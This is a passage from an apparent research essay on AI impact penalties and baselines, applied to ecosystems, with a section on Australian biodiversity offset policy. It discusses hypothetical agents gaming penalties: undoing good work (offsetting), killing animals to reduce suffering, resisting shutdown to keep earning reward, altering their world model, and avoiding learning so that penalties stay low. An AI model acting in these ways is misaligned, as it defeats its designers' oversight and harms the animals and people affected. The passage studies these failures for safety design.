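"Never acted" can mean that nobody ever switched the AI on, or that the AI was running and did nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, because an AI's mere presence can change things. Suppose a nature reserve dismisses its wardens when it switches on an AI. If the AI had never been switched on, the wardens would have kept poachers away from the deer, but if it had been running and idle, poachers would have shot them. An AI that shot the deer itself would therefore receive a large penalty under the first definition and perhaps none under the second.

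Krakovna and colleagues showed the main fault of the inaction baseline on a board called Vase, where the conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put, and agents without a penalty nearly always did. Many agents whose penalty used the inaction baseline took the vase off, collected their points and put it back on the belt to break.

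They did this because the vase is broken in the baseline. An intact vase counts as a departure, so the penalty continues at every step until the vase breaks. Researchers call it offsetting when an AI undoes its own effects, including good ones, to return to the baseline.

All the penalties that counted every change led to offsetting. Relative reachability avoided offsetting when it counted only losses and ignored delays. The agent could put the vase back at any time, so saving it put nothing out of reach and brought no penalty to offset. The offsetting returned with discounting, which penalizes even a short delay.

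The same thing could happen to a herd of deer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI earns 10 points on the day it cures the herd of a disease and loses 1 point for every week in which the deer are healthier than they would have been without the cure. After ten weeks, it has lost everything it earned. Bringing back the disease would stop the losses. If the disease would have killed the deer by then, the baseline contains no deer, and the AI would have to kill them to return to it.

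Lindner and colleagues attribute offsetting to rewards that cover finishing a task but leave out the consequences that made the task worth doing. Krakovna later proposed rewarding the AI in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the work. A suffering-minimizing AI already has a reward of this kind. If the cure prevents 2 units of suffering a week and the penalty is 1, the AI will leave the herd healthy for as long as it runs. Offsetting is therefore more of a danger with an AI given a single job, such as vaccinating one herd, than with one that counts suffering continuously.

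But Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the remedy. First, some tasks have no finished state to reward. Second, an AI that keeps receiving reward for finished work has a reason to avoid being switched off. Third, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore the harm its work is doing. The last objection seems the most serious for wildlife, because an AI that counts only suffering would also keep receiving reward for an empty forest.

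Offsetting an old change can itself do damage. Naiff and Goel warn that other people may have made decisions that depend on the change. Suppose an AI dams a stream for a temporary purpose, then ignores its impact for 20 years. By then newts have colonized the resulting pond and a village drinks from it. There is still no pond in the inaction baseline, so the AI has a reason to break the dam.

### A forest that people are already clearing

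A more basic problem with the inaction baseline is that the world without the AI may be getting worse. Suppose people are going to clear a forest in ten years. After that, the baseline has no forest either, so an AI that clears the forest today is penalized only for those ten years.

How much that reduces the AI's penalty depends on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the first ten years make up 65 percent of the total penalty for clearing a forest that would otherwise have stood forever. With a factor of 0.99, they make up only 10 percent. The penalty therefore falls more for the patient AI, which already has more reason to eliminate the forest.

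The earlier example had a wetland with three possible states (intact, free of a parasite, or empty of animals). If the date has passed and developers would have emptied the wetland by now, the baseline can reach only the empty state. An AI that has emptied the wetland itself can also reach only that state, so its penalty is zero. An AI that has kept the developers out can still reach all three states, two more than the baseline, but relative reachability ignores gains, so its penalty is also zero. If the measure counted gains too, the penalty for keeping the developers out would be 2/3, the same as for emptying a wetland that nobody was threatening.

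A penalty on all change is therefore at its worst here, because it both permits destruction and discourages rescue. Counting only losses stops the penalty from discouraging rescue, but the destruction still goes unpenalized.

Usually nobody knows whether people will clear a forest. If the designer averages the penalty over the possible baselines, an 80 percent chance of clearance cuts the penalty for eliminating the forest by 80 percent. The size of the penalty then depends heavily on who estimates that chance.

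### One step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline to prevent offsetting. This stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action. An AI that cures a herd of deer is penalized once, when it gives the cure. The next comparison starts from a healthy herd, so leaving the deer alone adds no penalty, but infecting them again would add one if the penalty covers all change. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did well on both Sushi and Vase.

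In its simplest form, however, the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison is made. When it breaks a few steps later, the agent isn't penalized, because the vase was already on the belt and would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The same goes for the earlier example of an AI that blocks the stream feeding a marsh.

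The remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what will happen if the AI does nothing from now on. The penalty compares two of these forecasts, one starting after the AI's action and the other after the AI has done nothing instead. The marsh dries out in the first and survives in the second, so the penalty for blocking the stream applies as soon as the AI blocks it.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future moment, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give each comparison a weight:

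weight of the comparison k steps ahead = (1 − γ) × γᵏ

These weights add up to 1, so a permanent loss that begins k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as the same loss today. If a step is a year and γ is 0.9, a marsh that dries out in 20 years counts 12 percent as much as one that dries out now. If γ is 0.99, it counts 82 percent as much. Discounting the penalty much more steeply than the reward would be risky, because the AI would count centuries of reduced suffering but give little weight to the slow death of an ecosystem.

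Rollouts also need a good forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for this, which is easy to do for a board with a conveyor belt, but no ecologist has such a model of a marsh.

### Damage that nobody goes back to fix

Krakovna pointed out in 2020 that the stepwise baseline also prevents desirable offsetting. In one of her examples, which Lindner and colleagues retell, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The open door then becomes part of the default, so closing it doesn't reduce the penalty.

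Her other example is a car driving along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian crossing. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at the same speed unless the agent acts. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. The plain inaction baseline would instead compare outcomes with a world where the car never left and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent would have a reason to stop.

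Comparing the outcome with a world in which the AI never acted gives the AI a reason to clean up after itself, but also a reason to undo its successes. Penalizing it once for each action removes both reasons. Lindner and colleagues say that what people want depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task or only a means to it. Neither baseline distinguishes the door, which the agent opened only to get out and should close, from the rescued vase, which it should leave off the belt.

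A self-spreading gene drive has the same structure as the moving car. Suppose an AI releases one to lower the fertility of rats on an island. It earns 60 points for the predicted fall in suffering and loses 40 as a penalty for the predicted spread. A year later some rats reach the mainland on a boat, and the drive begins to spread there. Releasing a second drive might stop it. Under the stepwise baseline, the spread across the mainland is now the default. Stopping it doesn't reduce any penalty, and if all change counts, stopping it adds one. If the AI hadn't foreseen the boat, it is never penalized for the mainland spread, because the penalty for the release depended on the forecast at the time.

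The inaction baseline always compares the actual world with one that has no gene drive. The penalty would grow as the drive spread through the mainland, which gives the AI a good reason to attempt a recall. The AI would have a similar reason to recall a drive that had stayed on the island and was working as intended.

One compromise is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the AI earns a reward. The agent on the Vase board would then have nothing to undo once it had collected its points. This works only if rewards are rare. A suffering-minimizing AI gets some reward at every step, so its baseline would restart at every step, which is the same as using the stepwise baseline.

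Naiff and Goel suggest another compromise: the AI chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. It would then close doors it opened during that period but leave earlier changes alone. For a gene drive, the period would have to cover the time it takes for something to go wrong, which might be decades. A period that long brings back the risk that the AI will undo a cure. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and that the field needs a new baseline.

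### When doing nothing does the damage

Both inaction baselines assume that an AI can't do much harm by doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road. At almost any moment, doing nothing means leaving the road and crashing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

Now suppose an AI runs the pumps that keep a wetland wet. If it does nothing, the pumps stop, the water drains away and most of the animals die. Switching the pumps off has the same result, so the penalty for it under the stepwise baseline is zero. Running the pumps for one more day carries hardly any penalty either, because the rollout assumes that the AI does nothing afterwards, so the wetland dries out just a day later. A suffering-minimizing AI could therefore empty this wetland without incurring a penalty.

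The plain inaction baseline gives opposite results depending on what "never acted" means. If it means that the AI sits idle, the wetland in the baseline dried out long ago, so the AI incurs no penalty for drying it, and a penalty on all change applies every day the AI keeps it wet. If it means that nobody switched the AI on, the old pump-keeper is still at work in the baseline, and drying the wetland incurs the full penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver.

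The obvious fix is to choose a better default, such as following the road for the car or last year's pumping schedule for the pumps. Krakovna and colleagues think it would be hard to define such a default without referring to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues say experts could design one by hand in some cases, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Whoever writes the schedule also decides how wet the wetland should be, and a water level that suits ducks may flood voles' nests.

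Comparing with inaction can also make trivial actions seem to have an enormous impact. Small causes can have large effects on the weather, and Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger could eventually delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. An AI that walked through a wood might similarly change which mice met, and within a few years almost every mouse there would be a different animal from the one in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect a penalty that counts such effects to stop the AI from acting at all, unless the designer makes the penalty so weak that it allows real damage. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at prediction. To avoid this problem, Naiff and Goel would count only effects that the AI can reasonably foresee.

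### What happened when regulators assumed a decline

Conservation regulators have argued about baselines for years, and their record is the closest thing to a field test of them. Biodiversity offset schemes let a developer destroy habitat in one place in return for a gain in another. ("Offset" here does not refer to an AI undoing its own work.) These schemes usually aim for no net loss, which requires a baseline to measure the loss against.

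One way to produce a gain is to protect a site that people would otherwise have cleared. Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, give the calculation for this "averted loss":

gain = (chance of loss without protection − chance of loss with protection) × area

Suppose a developer fully protects 100 hectares of woodland that was forecast to have a 40 percent chance of being lost. The developer is credited with saving 40 hectares and may clear 40 hectares elsewhere. If the real chance was 4 percent, protection saved only 4 hectares on average, and the deal caused a net loss of 36 hectares. An AI's inaction baseline relies on the same kind of forecast, and in both cases assuming more decline makes more destruction look harmless.

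*Locking in loss* (Maron, Bull and colleagues, 2015) examined offset policies across Australia. All the jurisdictions gave credit for averted loss, but few stated the decline they assumed. Maron and colleagues inferred the assumed rates from the credits and found losses of up to 4.2 percent a year in the extent or condition of vegetation. On average, the assumed decline was more than five times as steep as the recent loss of woody vegetation. At 4.2 percent a year, a site loses 58 percent of its value in 20 years, and at a fifth of that rate it loses 16 percent.

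Later evidence from individual deals suggests the problem is worse. *Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) examined five exchanges that the state of Victoria permitted in 2019 and 2020, and found that the scheme had probably overestimated the gains from averted loss by a factor of 3 to 240. If the same is true across the whole scheme, up to 86 percent of the offsets that developers bought don't make up for the damage. Five deals are a small sample, but the error is in the same direction as in the earlier work.

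*Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons, 2017) reports that averted loss supplied 82 percent of offsets under the state's earlier law. *Five years of offsetting native vegetation* (Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,395 more recent assessments from the same state. Active restoration made up less than 20 percent of the offset area, and most of the gains depended on managing threats to existing vegetation. Gordon and colleagues couldn't tell whether gains matched losses in individual deals, but concluded that the programme as a whole was unlikely to achieve no net loss. One reason is that the damage is immediate and permanent, while the gains are supposed to build up over 20 years.

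Maseyk and colleagues explain why the estimates tend to err in one direction. Developers save money when a protected site looks doomed without protection. Even honest assessors may overrate the danger if somebody has recently built nearby, or if the site is so valuable that the thought of losing it is frightening. An AI with accurate forecasts might avoid these mistakes, but an AI that relied on forecasts from a company that wanted the land would repeat them.

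Better forecasts wouldn't solve the whole problem, though. When a scheme measures gains against a falling baseline, the best it can achieve is the predicted decline, which is what Maron and colleagues mean by locking in loss. An economist's blog post, Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025), warns about assumed rates of decline that "whatever is assumed will become the reality." An AI that faced no penalty for removing a forest, because people would probably have removed it anyway, could make that prediction come true in much the same way.

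Some regulators have therefore gone back to something like the starting-state baseline. Maseyk and colleagues report that an accounting system for New Zealand's Department of Conservation uses a fixed baseline, so nobody can earn credit by preventing a predicted loss. They note that protecting a site from a genuine threat also earns nothing, which is a drawback. A developer doesn't pay when a stranger clears a wood, and so gains nothing by saving it. An AI with a starting-state baseline would be penalized for that loss whoever caused it.

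Australia recently had the same argument at national level. The government's 2025 *Draft Policy Position* on offsets proposed a "static baseline from approval date" and allowed credit for averted loss only where the danger was clear and imminent. But it also described the baseline as what would have happened without the offset, which differs from a static baseline for any habitat in decline. The renewable energy industry's Clean Energy Council, in its *CEC submission DCCEEW regarding the exposure draft of the National Environmental Standard* (2026), asked for separate definitions of a site's present condition and its expected future condition. The Biodiversity Council's *Submission to the National Environmental Standard for Environmental Offsets* (2026), written by scientists, called for the static baseline to be written into the law itself.

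Shea, Rafie and colleagues (2026) report in *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data* that the final standard, which the government registered in August 2026, has one baseline for the site that a project damages and another for the site that compensates for it. The standard requires a "net gain", but the environmental lawyers at EDO complain in *First four EPBC Standards have been made* (2026) that nobody has yet defined the term meaningfully, so decision-makers can interpret it as they like. The designer of an impact penalty has to put a definite state of the world into the formula, whereas a government can leave a word vague and let officials argue about it.

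A static baseline is also less of a problem for regulators than it would be for an AI's designers. A powerful AI might take measures that a property developer wouldn't, such as netting the swallows or dredging every pond in the district, to keep the landscape as it was on the baseline date.

### What each baseline takes for granted

The table shows four cases under each of the three baselines, assuming a penalty that counts all change. "Cure" means ending a disease that was already present when the AI started work, and "rescue" means saving an ecosystem that people would otherwise have destroyed.

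| Baseline | Elimination | Natural change | Rescue from decline | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Penalty for as long as the ecosystem is gone | Penalty, so the AI has a reason to prevent it | Avoids a penalty | Penalty for as long as the cure lasts |
| Inaction | Penalty only for as long as the ecosystem would have survived | No penalty | Penalty for as long as the ecosystem survives | Penalty for as long as the cure lasts, so the AI may bring the disease back |
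| Stepwise inaction | One penalty, or almost none if doing nothing would also destroy the ecosystem | No penalty | A penalty for each action that helps | One penalty, and no reason to bring the disease back |

If the penalty counts only losses of reachability, rescue incurs no penalty under any of the three baselines, and neither does a cure that the AI could easily reverse. The entries for elimination stay much the same.

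Each of these baselines favours some states of the world over others. Turner and colleagues say that each rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the designers' true goals. The starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that the world already suited those goals when the AI arrived. Applied to a forest, it favours whatever mixture of owls, ticks and diseases was there that day, and treats later changes as damage.

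The inaction baseline is based on the assumption that the processes already under way, including predation, parasitism and commercial logging, would produce good results if the AI didn't intervene. Someone who thinks nature should take its course may agree about predation and parasitism but strongly disagree about logging.

The stepwise baseline assumes that the world keeps adjusting to what the AI has done. Turner and colleagues were thinking of people, who can respond as the AI acts. This makes sense in a factory, where somebody will notice spilled paint and mop it up, but there may be nobody to notice if a gene drive escapes into a remote forest.

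All three also include in the baseline any suffering that would have continued without the AI. If a deer was going to die of a disease, letting it die adds nothing to the penalty, but curing it counts as an impact. People who think wild animal suffering is an emergency would consider this backwards.

A designer could instead choose a baseline that describes a good world, such as a forest full of songbirds and healthy deer, with no ticks. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why this is risky. An AI can always reach a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but it may be unable to get close to an ideal one. It would then have to choose between different ways of falling short, and people may not like or understand its choice. Armstrong's example is an AI that takes control of every human brain because that is the easiest way to bring everything else closer to the ideal.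 In the forest, if the AI can't get rid of the ticks any other way, it might come closest to the ideal by killing the deer they feed on.

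## Whose options are counted, and in what description of the world

Even with a perfect baseline, an impact penalty protects an ecosystem only if losing the ecosystem raises the penalty. Whether it does depends on whose abilities the formula measures and which facts about the world go into it. If the designer gets either wrong, the AI could kill a coral reef and receive almost no penalty.

### What the AI itself can still do

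Relative reachability treats a state as reachable if the AI's own best policy can get there, and AUP measures how well the AI could pursue each auxiliary reward. Naiff and Goel call both measures "indexical", meaning relative to one agent. Neither formula has a term for what others can do, such as a fishing village that may lose its livelihood when a reef dies.

Turner conceded in 2020 that distance is a problem for AUP, because if a vase broke on the other side of the planet, the loss would never show up in the AI's calculation of how well it could pursue its goals. The same is true of a remote reef. Suppose an AI in Rotterdam orders a chemical, and waste from the factory that makes it kills a reef in the Pacific. Suppose also that one of the AI's auxiliary rewards gives a point for every step it spends at the living reef, which is 100 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward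 was worth only about 0.0003 points before the reef died, compared with 10 for a similar reward close at hand, so the reef's death hardly affects the penalty. With a factor of 0.99, it would have been worth 37 points compared with 100, and the loss would affect the penalty much more.

If an AI has many options, destroying even a nearby reef might barely reduce the reward it can get. Suppose it can quickly reach 1,000 states of the world, the reef is alive in half of them, and an auxiliary reward gives each state a random number between 0 and 1. The AI would get the most reward by going to the highest-scoring state and staying there. The highest of 1,000 random numbers is about 0.999 on average, and the highest of 500 is about 0.998. Killing the reef therefore reduces the reward the AI could get by about a thousandth, even though it makes half the states unreachable. Under undiscounted relative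 reachability, the loss would be 1/2.

In its exact form, relative reachability also handles distance better. If the description of the world includes the reef, killing it makes every state with a living reef unreachable, wherever the AI is. But Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough AI can do drastic things and remain able to achieve its goals. An AI with frozen coral larvae and a fleet of submarines might be able to rebuild the reef, so an undiscounted penalty would count the living reef as still reachable, even if the AI never rebuilt it and the village couldn't.

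An AI's own options depend a little on other creatures. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports an argument by Dmitri Gallow that an AI might lose options by disempowering humans, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. An AI that wiped out a troop of monkeys would likewise lose every option that involves them. But this protects the monkeys only weakly, because an AI can value its options somewhat and still give up a few for a large reward.

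A penalty tied to one agent may also miss what its successors do.

### Limiting power and preventing damage

Turner thinks the two jobs of impact measures are to stop an AI from gaining power and to stop it from damaging things people value. He has concentrated on power because he thinks preventing damage by a superhuman AI is hopeless unless the AI is also kept from gaining power. He expects that if limiting power has a clean solution, it won't require a description of what people care about. He thinks preventing damage eventually will require one, since some effects matter only because of people's values (running over a cat rather than a pigeon, for example) and others are too far from the AI to affect its options.

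Limiting power could do a lot to protect ecosystems on a planetary scale, because AUP penalizes an AI for gathering the means to destroy them. Local elimination is different because an AI can do it with power that people have already handed over, on which AUP has much less effect. An AI that runs the dams on a river can dry out the delta without acquiring anything new. An AI with a tank of pesticide can poison one pond after another, and if the reward for poisoning the first is greater than the penalty, the same is probably true of the thousandth.

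Limiting an AI's power could also hinder large-scale help for animals. Vaccinating a continent's foxes takes laboratories and aircraft, which would also be useful for many other goals. For ponds, and any other ecosystem an AI could eliminate with the power it already has, protection depends mostly on Turner's second job, which requires a description of the world that includes the animals.

### Billions of features

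Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the AI's own abilities. They describe the world with an enormous list of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values would be if someone switched it on and if nobody did. The penalty is the biggest difference:

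penalty = largest value, over all combinations, of |P(combination, AI on) − P(combination, AI never on)|

Most of these features don't matter to anyone in themselves but serve as a tripwire. If the list has millions or billions of varied entries, an AI can hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the features, because the AI only needs its best estimate of how it would affect them. The features don't need perfect definitions either. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a stock exchange's closing figures could be defined as the signal on a particular wire.

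A list like this can include measurements taken at any distance, so a designer could protect the Pacific reef by including the cloudiness of the water, the catch landed at the nearest port and the reading from an underwater microphone.

However, the formula has a weakness because it uses exact combinations. Suppose that everything apart from the reef (the weather, share prices and so on) could turn out in 1,000 equally likely ways, and that the reef will live if the AI stays off and die if someone switches it on. Switching the AI on then lowers the probability of each combination with a living reef from 1/1,000 to zero, and raises the probability of each one with a dead reef from zero to 1/1,000. The largest difference is 1/1,000, although the reef's fate has changed completely. Adding up all the differences and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein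 say that softer versions of their formula could work, and one seems necessary for ecosystems.

They also warn that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the features to whatever values it liked. For example, it could kill the reef and play a recording of snapping shrimp into the microphone. The tripwire has to trigger before the AI becomes that powerful.

### What to count in a forest

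Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to draw on human values, not just physics, to determine which changes are relevant. They retell a thought experiment of Armstrong's in which an AI works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years the planets' orbits will shift noticeably. Measured by the mass it moves, killing every human would be trivial in comparison, but people care about human lives much more than about orbits.

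Biologists could reasonably describe a forest in several ways, and the choice would greatly affect the penalty. The table uses invented figures to compare a natural forest of 1,000 hectares with a timber plantation on the same land, and with the same forest soon after an AI has removed all its animals.

| What the description records | Natural forest | Plantation | Forest without animals |
|---|---|---|---|
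| Species | 2,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Individual animals | 10 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| Living biomass | 300,000 tonnes | 240,000 tonnes | 299,000 tonnes |
| Carbon absorbed per year | 2,000 tonnes | 6,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |

Replacing the forest with a timber plantation is a greater loss than killing all its animals if the description counts species, but a slightly smaller loss if it counts individual animals. If it measures biomass, the plantation is a moderate change, while killing every animal is a change of only 0.3 percent, because nearly all the biomass is in the trees. The plantation absorbs three times as much carbon as the forest, so a penalty that counts only losses of this function wouldn't discourage planting it.

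A suffering-minimizing AI would have the most reason to choose the option in the last column. If impact were measured by biomass or carbon, it would face almost no penalty for doing so.

The designer could record all four quantities and penalize the largest proportional change. That would penalize the loss of the animals, but it would also penalize ending a disease if the total number of animals then doubled. Adding features means fewer harms go unpenalized, but it doesn't make harmful changes easier to distinguish from beneficial ones.

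Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining low impact as being undetectable. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. Their formal version asks how much evidence from the future an ideal observer would need to work out whether anyone had switched the AI on. This might be a sensible way to limit an AI's influence on history, but it would protect wild animals poorly, because most of them live and die without leaving traces that people could find. If a pond's animals vanished without leaving such traces, the impact would count as low however many there had been.

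Even a good description of the world might not last. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced AI may do better by changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then lose control over how finely it describes things. Suppose the designers included the feature "living coral". A coral is an animal with algae living inside it. When the water gets too warm, it bleaches, meaning it loses the algae, and it may starve. An AI that came to understand this would have to decide whether bleached coral still counted as living. Naiff and Goel also worry that an AI has a reason to alter its own model of the world until its actions seem to have little impact. They found little research on either problem.

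### Only what the AI can predict

The more detailed the description, the more trouble chaos causes. In the previous section, a walk through a wood might change which mice are born. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point with an election. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it shouldn't count as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close vote.

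If every action eventually changes almost everything, a penalty on total change will be close to its maximum whatever the AI does, so it will give the AI little reason to prefer walking through a forest to burning it down.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Suppose a wood has a 10 percent chance of flooding next winter. If the AI walks through it today, tiny changes in the air might cause or prevent a flood, so a comparison of two exact futures might find the wood flooded in one and dry in the other. But as far as anyone can predict, the chance of a flood is still 10 percent, so the walk has no impact. If the AI opens a sluice upstream and the chance rises to 95 percent, the impact is large. Lindner and colleagues thought this a promising direction in 2021 but didn't know of any penalty that used it.

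The size of the penalty still depends on how the world is described. Suppose an AI puts out poison that will kill 100 of the 10,000 birds in a valley, and nobody can predict which ones. Each bird's chance of survival falls by 1 percentage point. If the description has a separate feature for every bird and the penalty is based on the largest change in any one feature, the penalty will be tiny. If the description instead has a single feature for the number of living birds, the change in that feature will include all 100 deaths.

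A penalty on only predictable change is poorly suited to ecosystems, where the effects of an action are often hard to predict. Removing one insect species may do nothing, or it may affect the birds that eat it, the plants it pollinates and everything that depends on them. Schimpf and Fluri argue that the forecasts that relative reachability and AUP need are impossible to compute properly, because the uncertainties accumulate. They think even an AI that fully understood human values might cause a catastrophe, because it wouldn't know the consequences of its actions.

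Ignorance also lowers the penalty. Suppose that removing a beetle has a 50 percent chance of ruining a forest, but the AI, using a poor model, estimates the chance at 2 percent. If the penalty is proportional to the estimated chance, it will be 25 times too small. The AI would also have a reason not to study the beetle further, because a better model would only increase the penalty for removing it. Schimpf and Fluri suggest that future methods should let an AI account for its own uncertainty. A cautious designer might have it use the highest plausible chance of ruin, though in a forest that could rule out almost any action.

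Deliberate elimination is much easier to deal with than accidental elimination. An AI that empties a wetland to reduce suffering does so because it expects the animals to be gone, and a penalty on predictable change can be based on that same forecast. Such a penalty could therefore work against an AI that means to destroy an ecosystem, provided that the description of the world includes the animals, but it would do much less about an AI that destroys one by accident.

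### Learning from people what counts

Designers might not have to write the description themselves. In the 2020 discussion where Turner made his concession, Krakovna said she wanted to rely as little as possible on concepts such as "cat" or "pigeon", but agreed that impact measures probably need them. She thought an AI might learn them by observing the world, including how people have arranged it. The penalty could then use the state weights Krakovna and colleagues suggested, giving more weight to states in which cats or pigeons are alive.

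An AI that learned what people value from how they have arranged the world might undervalue nature. A dairy farm on a drained marsh is good evidence that somebody wanted milk, but also that people were willing to lose the marsh, so an AI could reasonably conclude that marshes deserve little weight.

Naiff and Goel would ask people to judge impact directly. They argue that this should be easier than teaching an AI human values, because people disagree less about whether a change is big than about whether it is good. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. Overestimating impact also does fairly little harm, because it only makes the AI less useful. They suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, much as developers already train language models on human feedback. When people disagree, the AI could use the highest rating.

 

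This approach works well for preventing elimination. Someone who loves forests and someone who thinks of them as places of misery could agree that emptying one would be an enormous change. The highest-rating rule would protect even an obscure frog if one person in the world cared about it. But the same two people would probably agree that ridding the forest of disease would be an enormous change, so the rule would restrict help too. It might restrict almost any action, since somebody among eight billion people might object.

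### Counting what others can do

Another reply is to keep the idea of preserving options but count somebody else's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an AI partly for how well others can do once it has finished its task. Leaving out discounting, the total is:

total reward = α₁ × task reward + α₂ × average value of the final state to others

The two "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set how much the AI's own task counts compared with everyone else. The AI needs only a list of possible values and their probabilities, and doesn't have to know how many others there are. In gridworld experiments, different coefficients produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

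Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact wetland is worth 10 to its frogs, 10 to its herons and nothing to a farmer, while a drained one is worth 6 to the farmer and nothing to the animals. With equal weights, the average is 6.7 for the intact wetland and 2 for the drained one, so draining it lowers the AI's score by 4.7 × α₂. Vaccinating the frogs might raise the intact wetland's value to them from 10 to 13, which would raise the average by 1 and the AI's score by α₂. Rewarding this improvement is an advantage over AUP, which would count it as an impact.

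Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that penalizes losses without rewarding gains. Draining the wetland then incurs a penalty of 6.7 points, because the farmer's gain no longer offsets the animals' loss, and the vaccine receives neither a bonus nor a penalty. A third version counts only the lowest value on the list. It scores the two wetlands the same, since somebody gets nothing in each.

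All of this depends on where the values come from. If the value function assigned to the frogs counts only their suffering, an intact wetland has negative value for them, and draining it looks like an improvement.

Recent work measures people's abilities instead of their welfare. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that an AI should at least evaluate, and ideally preserve, the agency of other humans whom its actions may affect. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make human power the AI's objective. They develop the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want. A goal scores 1 if the world already meets it, and otherwise the discounted probability that the person will achieve it. With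 the setting they recommend, a person's power is:

power = log₂ (sum of the squared scores of all possible goals)

Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals therefore has 3 bits of power.

This measure can register a remote reef, because a person may want the reef to be alive without ever going there. But it also counts the possible goal of the reef being dead. Suppose these are the only two goals, and people would score 0.5 on the second if they tried to kill the reef. While the reef lives, the sum is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, which gives 0.32 bits. Once it has died for good, the sum is 1, which gives 0 bits, and people have lost a choice. If they could never have killed the reef themselves, the sum would be 1 before and after its death, and the measure would register no loss. Other goals, such as fishing or diving there, would add to the loss.

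### Could animals be among the others?

Nothing in the mathematics limits these methods to humans. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include "reactive processes such as climate or waterways" among the things an AI should consider, and a frog more plausibly has interests than a river does. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an AI that projects its own kinds of reward onto other agents, without assuming that they are computers or that anyone knows what they want. This approach removes one obstacle to including animals, but the projection has to be roughly accurate, and a robot's rewards may be a poor guide to what matters to a frog.

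Heitzig and Potham would need a model of how an animal behaves when it has a particular goal. Biologists could probably supply a rough one for a frog looking for water or a mate. Conflicts between animals are harder to handle. For example, a heron's options include eating the frog, and a warble fly needs a deer as a host. A designer could give each species its own caring coefficient, but would then be deciding how much each one matters, as Katz does with beavers and mosquitoes.

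Numbers cause a further problem. To combine the power of many people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least:

combined power = −log₂ (sum over individuals of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

Here ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. If the formula is applied to frogs with ξ equal to 1, a frog that can achieve any of four goals has 2 bits of power and adds 1/4 to the sum. A hundred such frogs have a combined power of about −4.6, while ten have about −1.3, so the smaller population scores higher. If dead frogs stayed in the sum with no power, killing a frog would lower the score, but preventing births would still raise it. Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given, so they don't face this problem in the same form, but an AI that could prevent frog births would.

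Averaging wouldn't solve the problem, because removing the animals with the fewest options raises the average. Adding up each animal's power would protect large populations, but it would favour species that produce enormous numbers of young. A million cod larvae with 1 bit each would count for 100 times as much as a thousand seals with 10 bits each, even though nearly all the larvae would soon die.

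## Whether the penalty can outweigh the objective

Even if a designer chooses a good baseline and describes the world well enough that the penalty counts the full loss of a forest, a large enough reward will outweigh it. Impact penalties are meant to allow this, because an AI has to make some changes to do its task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But if a suffering-minimizing AI does its task by killing animals, the forest's survival depends on how the reward for killing them compares with the penalty.

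TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, gives the rule for choosing between two plans. (TurnTrout is Turner's forum name.) In terms of the penalty weight β, the AI prefers the plan with the larger impact whenever

β < extra reward / extra impact

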